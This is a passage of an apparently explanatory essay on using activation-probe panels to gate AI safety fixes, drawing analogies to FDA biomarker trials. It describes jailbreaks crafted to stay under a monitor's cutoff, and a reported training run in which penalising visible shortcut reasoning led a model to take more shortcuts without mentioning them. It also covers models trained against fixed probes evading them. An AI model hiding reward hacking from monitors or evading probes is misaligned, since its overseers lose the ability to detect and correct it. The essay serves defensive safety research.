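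They also found that the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the best one for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. A developer should therefore choose the gate and the steering vector separately, even when both concern the same behaviour.

A gate also gives attackers a cutoff to evade, which applying the fix everywhere would not. A jailbreak that keeps the panel's score below the cutoff reaches the unfixed model. Erramilli's backdoor tests used stored attacks that did not adapt to the monitor, so they don't measure how well a gate would work against attacks that do. If users can try many wordings of the same request, the guided policy may do much worse than it did in its trial.

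### Prompts that the fix does not help

Of the 100 failures that remain under the guided policy, 70 are on marker-negative prompts. According to the panel, this fix won't help there, but those failures are as harmful as before and need a different fix. A developer who reports only the improvement on marker-positive prompts can easily forget them. For example, steering towards "I don't know" hardly affects Sadeghi and Becker's confident errors, so a fix that supplies the missing fact, such as a search tool, may work better.

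The FDA encourages most trials to include some marker-negative patients for a related reason. Markers often don't separate responders neatly from non-responders, and doctors may want to prescribe the drug to marker-negative patients as well as marker-positive ones. The agency considers data on marker-negative patients more important when there are many of them, when the drug could seriously harm them, and when patients can't tell whether the drug is working. Patients can't tell whether a pill has prevented a heart attack, for example, though they can tell whether a painkiller has helped. Users are in a similar position with a safety fix, because they can't tell whether an answer was harmless because of the fix.

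Testing a second fix on the first one's non-responders requires a control group that gets the first fix again. The FDA describes a trial in patients whose pain had not responded to the drug celecoxib. Investigators randomly assigned them to either a similar drug, rofecoxib, or celecoxib again. Both groups improved considerably, with no difference between them. Without the celecoxib group, the investigators would have wrongly concluded that rofecoxib works where celecoxib fails.

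The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. In the earlier example of false responders, every prompt had a true drop of 20 points, and about 700 of 1,000 missed the 30-point cutoff by chance. Those 700 had an average measured drop of about 13 points. If the developer tested an exact copy of the fix on them, the average would rise to 20, and the copy would look like an improvement. The developer should therefore rerun the first fix on the same prompts, with fresh answers, and compare the second fix with those results.

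Marker-negative prompts also need continued monitoring, because failures that the panel misses end up among them. Suppose drift makes the panel miss 1,500 marker-positive prompts and flag 1,500 marker-negative ones instead. The panel would still flag 30% of prompts, so checking that share would not reveal the problem. But the failure rate among unflagged prompts would rise from 1% to almost 1.9%. Grading about 1,800 randomly chosen answers to unflagged prompts would give a 90% chance of detecting the change.

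### Why a marker should not become a training target

If a developer trains a model to improve its scores on a good panel, the training rewards any change that moves the scores, including changes that leave the behaviour as it was. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If training pushed every score below the cutoff without changing the model's behaviour, the guided policy would never apply the fix, and failures in the example would return to 220.

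Google did something similar by accident when it applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that removed the reasoning from view, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned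 rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

Training against a fixed probe, which reads activations rather than reasoning text, can fail in the same way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tested a remedy, updating the probe as the model changed. After each training step, the researchers ran the original labelled texts through the current model and adjusted the probe to its new activations. This substantially reduced harmful answers from two small models and made a third more honest. After training, a new probe could still detect each property about as well as before. The safer models rarely refused harmful requests and often answered as if the request were innocent, as when one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas in response to a request for a bomb-making tutorial.

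So a blanket rule against training on probes would be too strict. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, likewise found that retraining the probes after fine-tuning the model restored most of their accuracy, while using a varied set of probes from the start helped little. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* treats it as an open question whether probes can withstand models that try to evade them, particularly when developers optimise against the scores.

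The remedy is also much harder to apply to a predictive panel, because the developer would have to remeasure the model's responses to the fix after every training step. Even then, a lower score would mean only that a prompt gains less from the fix, which could be because the model has become safer or because its failures have become harder to repair.

The safest course is to train on behaviour, or on separate probes, and keep the panel for selecting prompts. The panel should not be used to choose between models either, because a developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest panel scores has optimised against the panel, though less strongly than by training on it directly.
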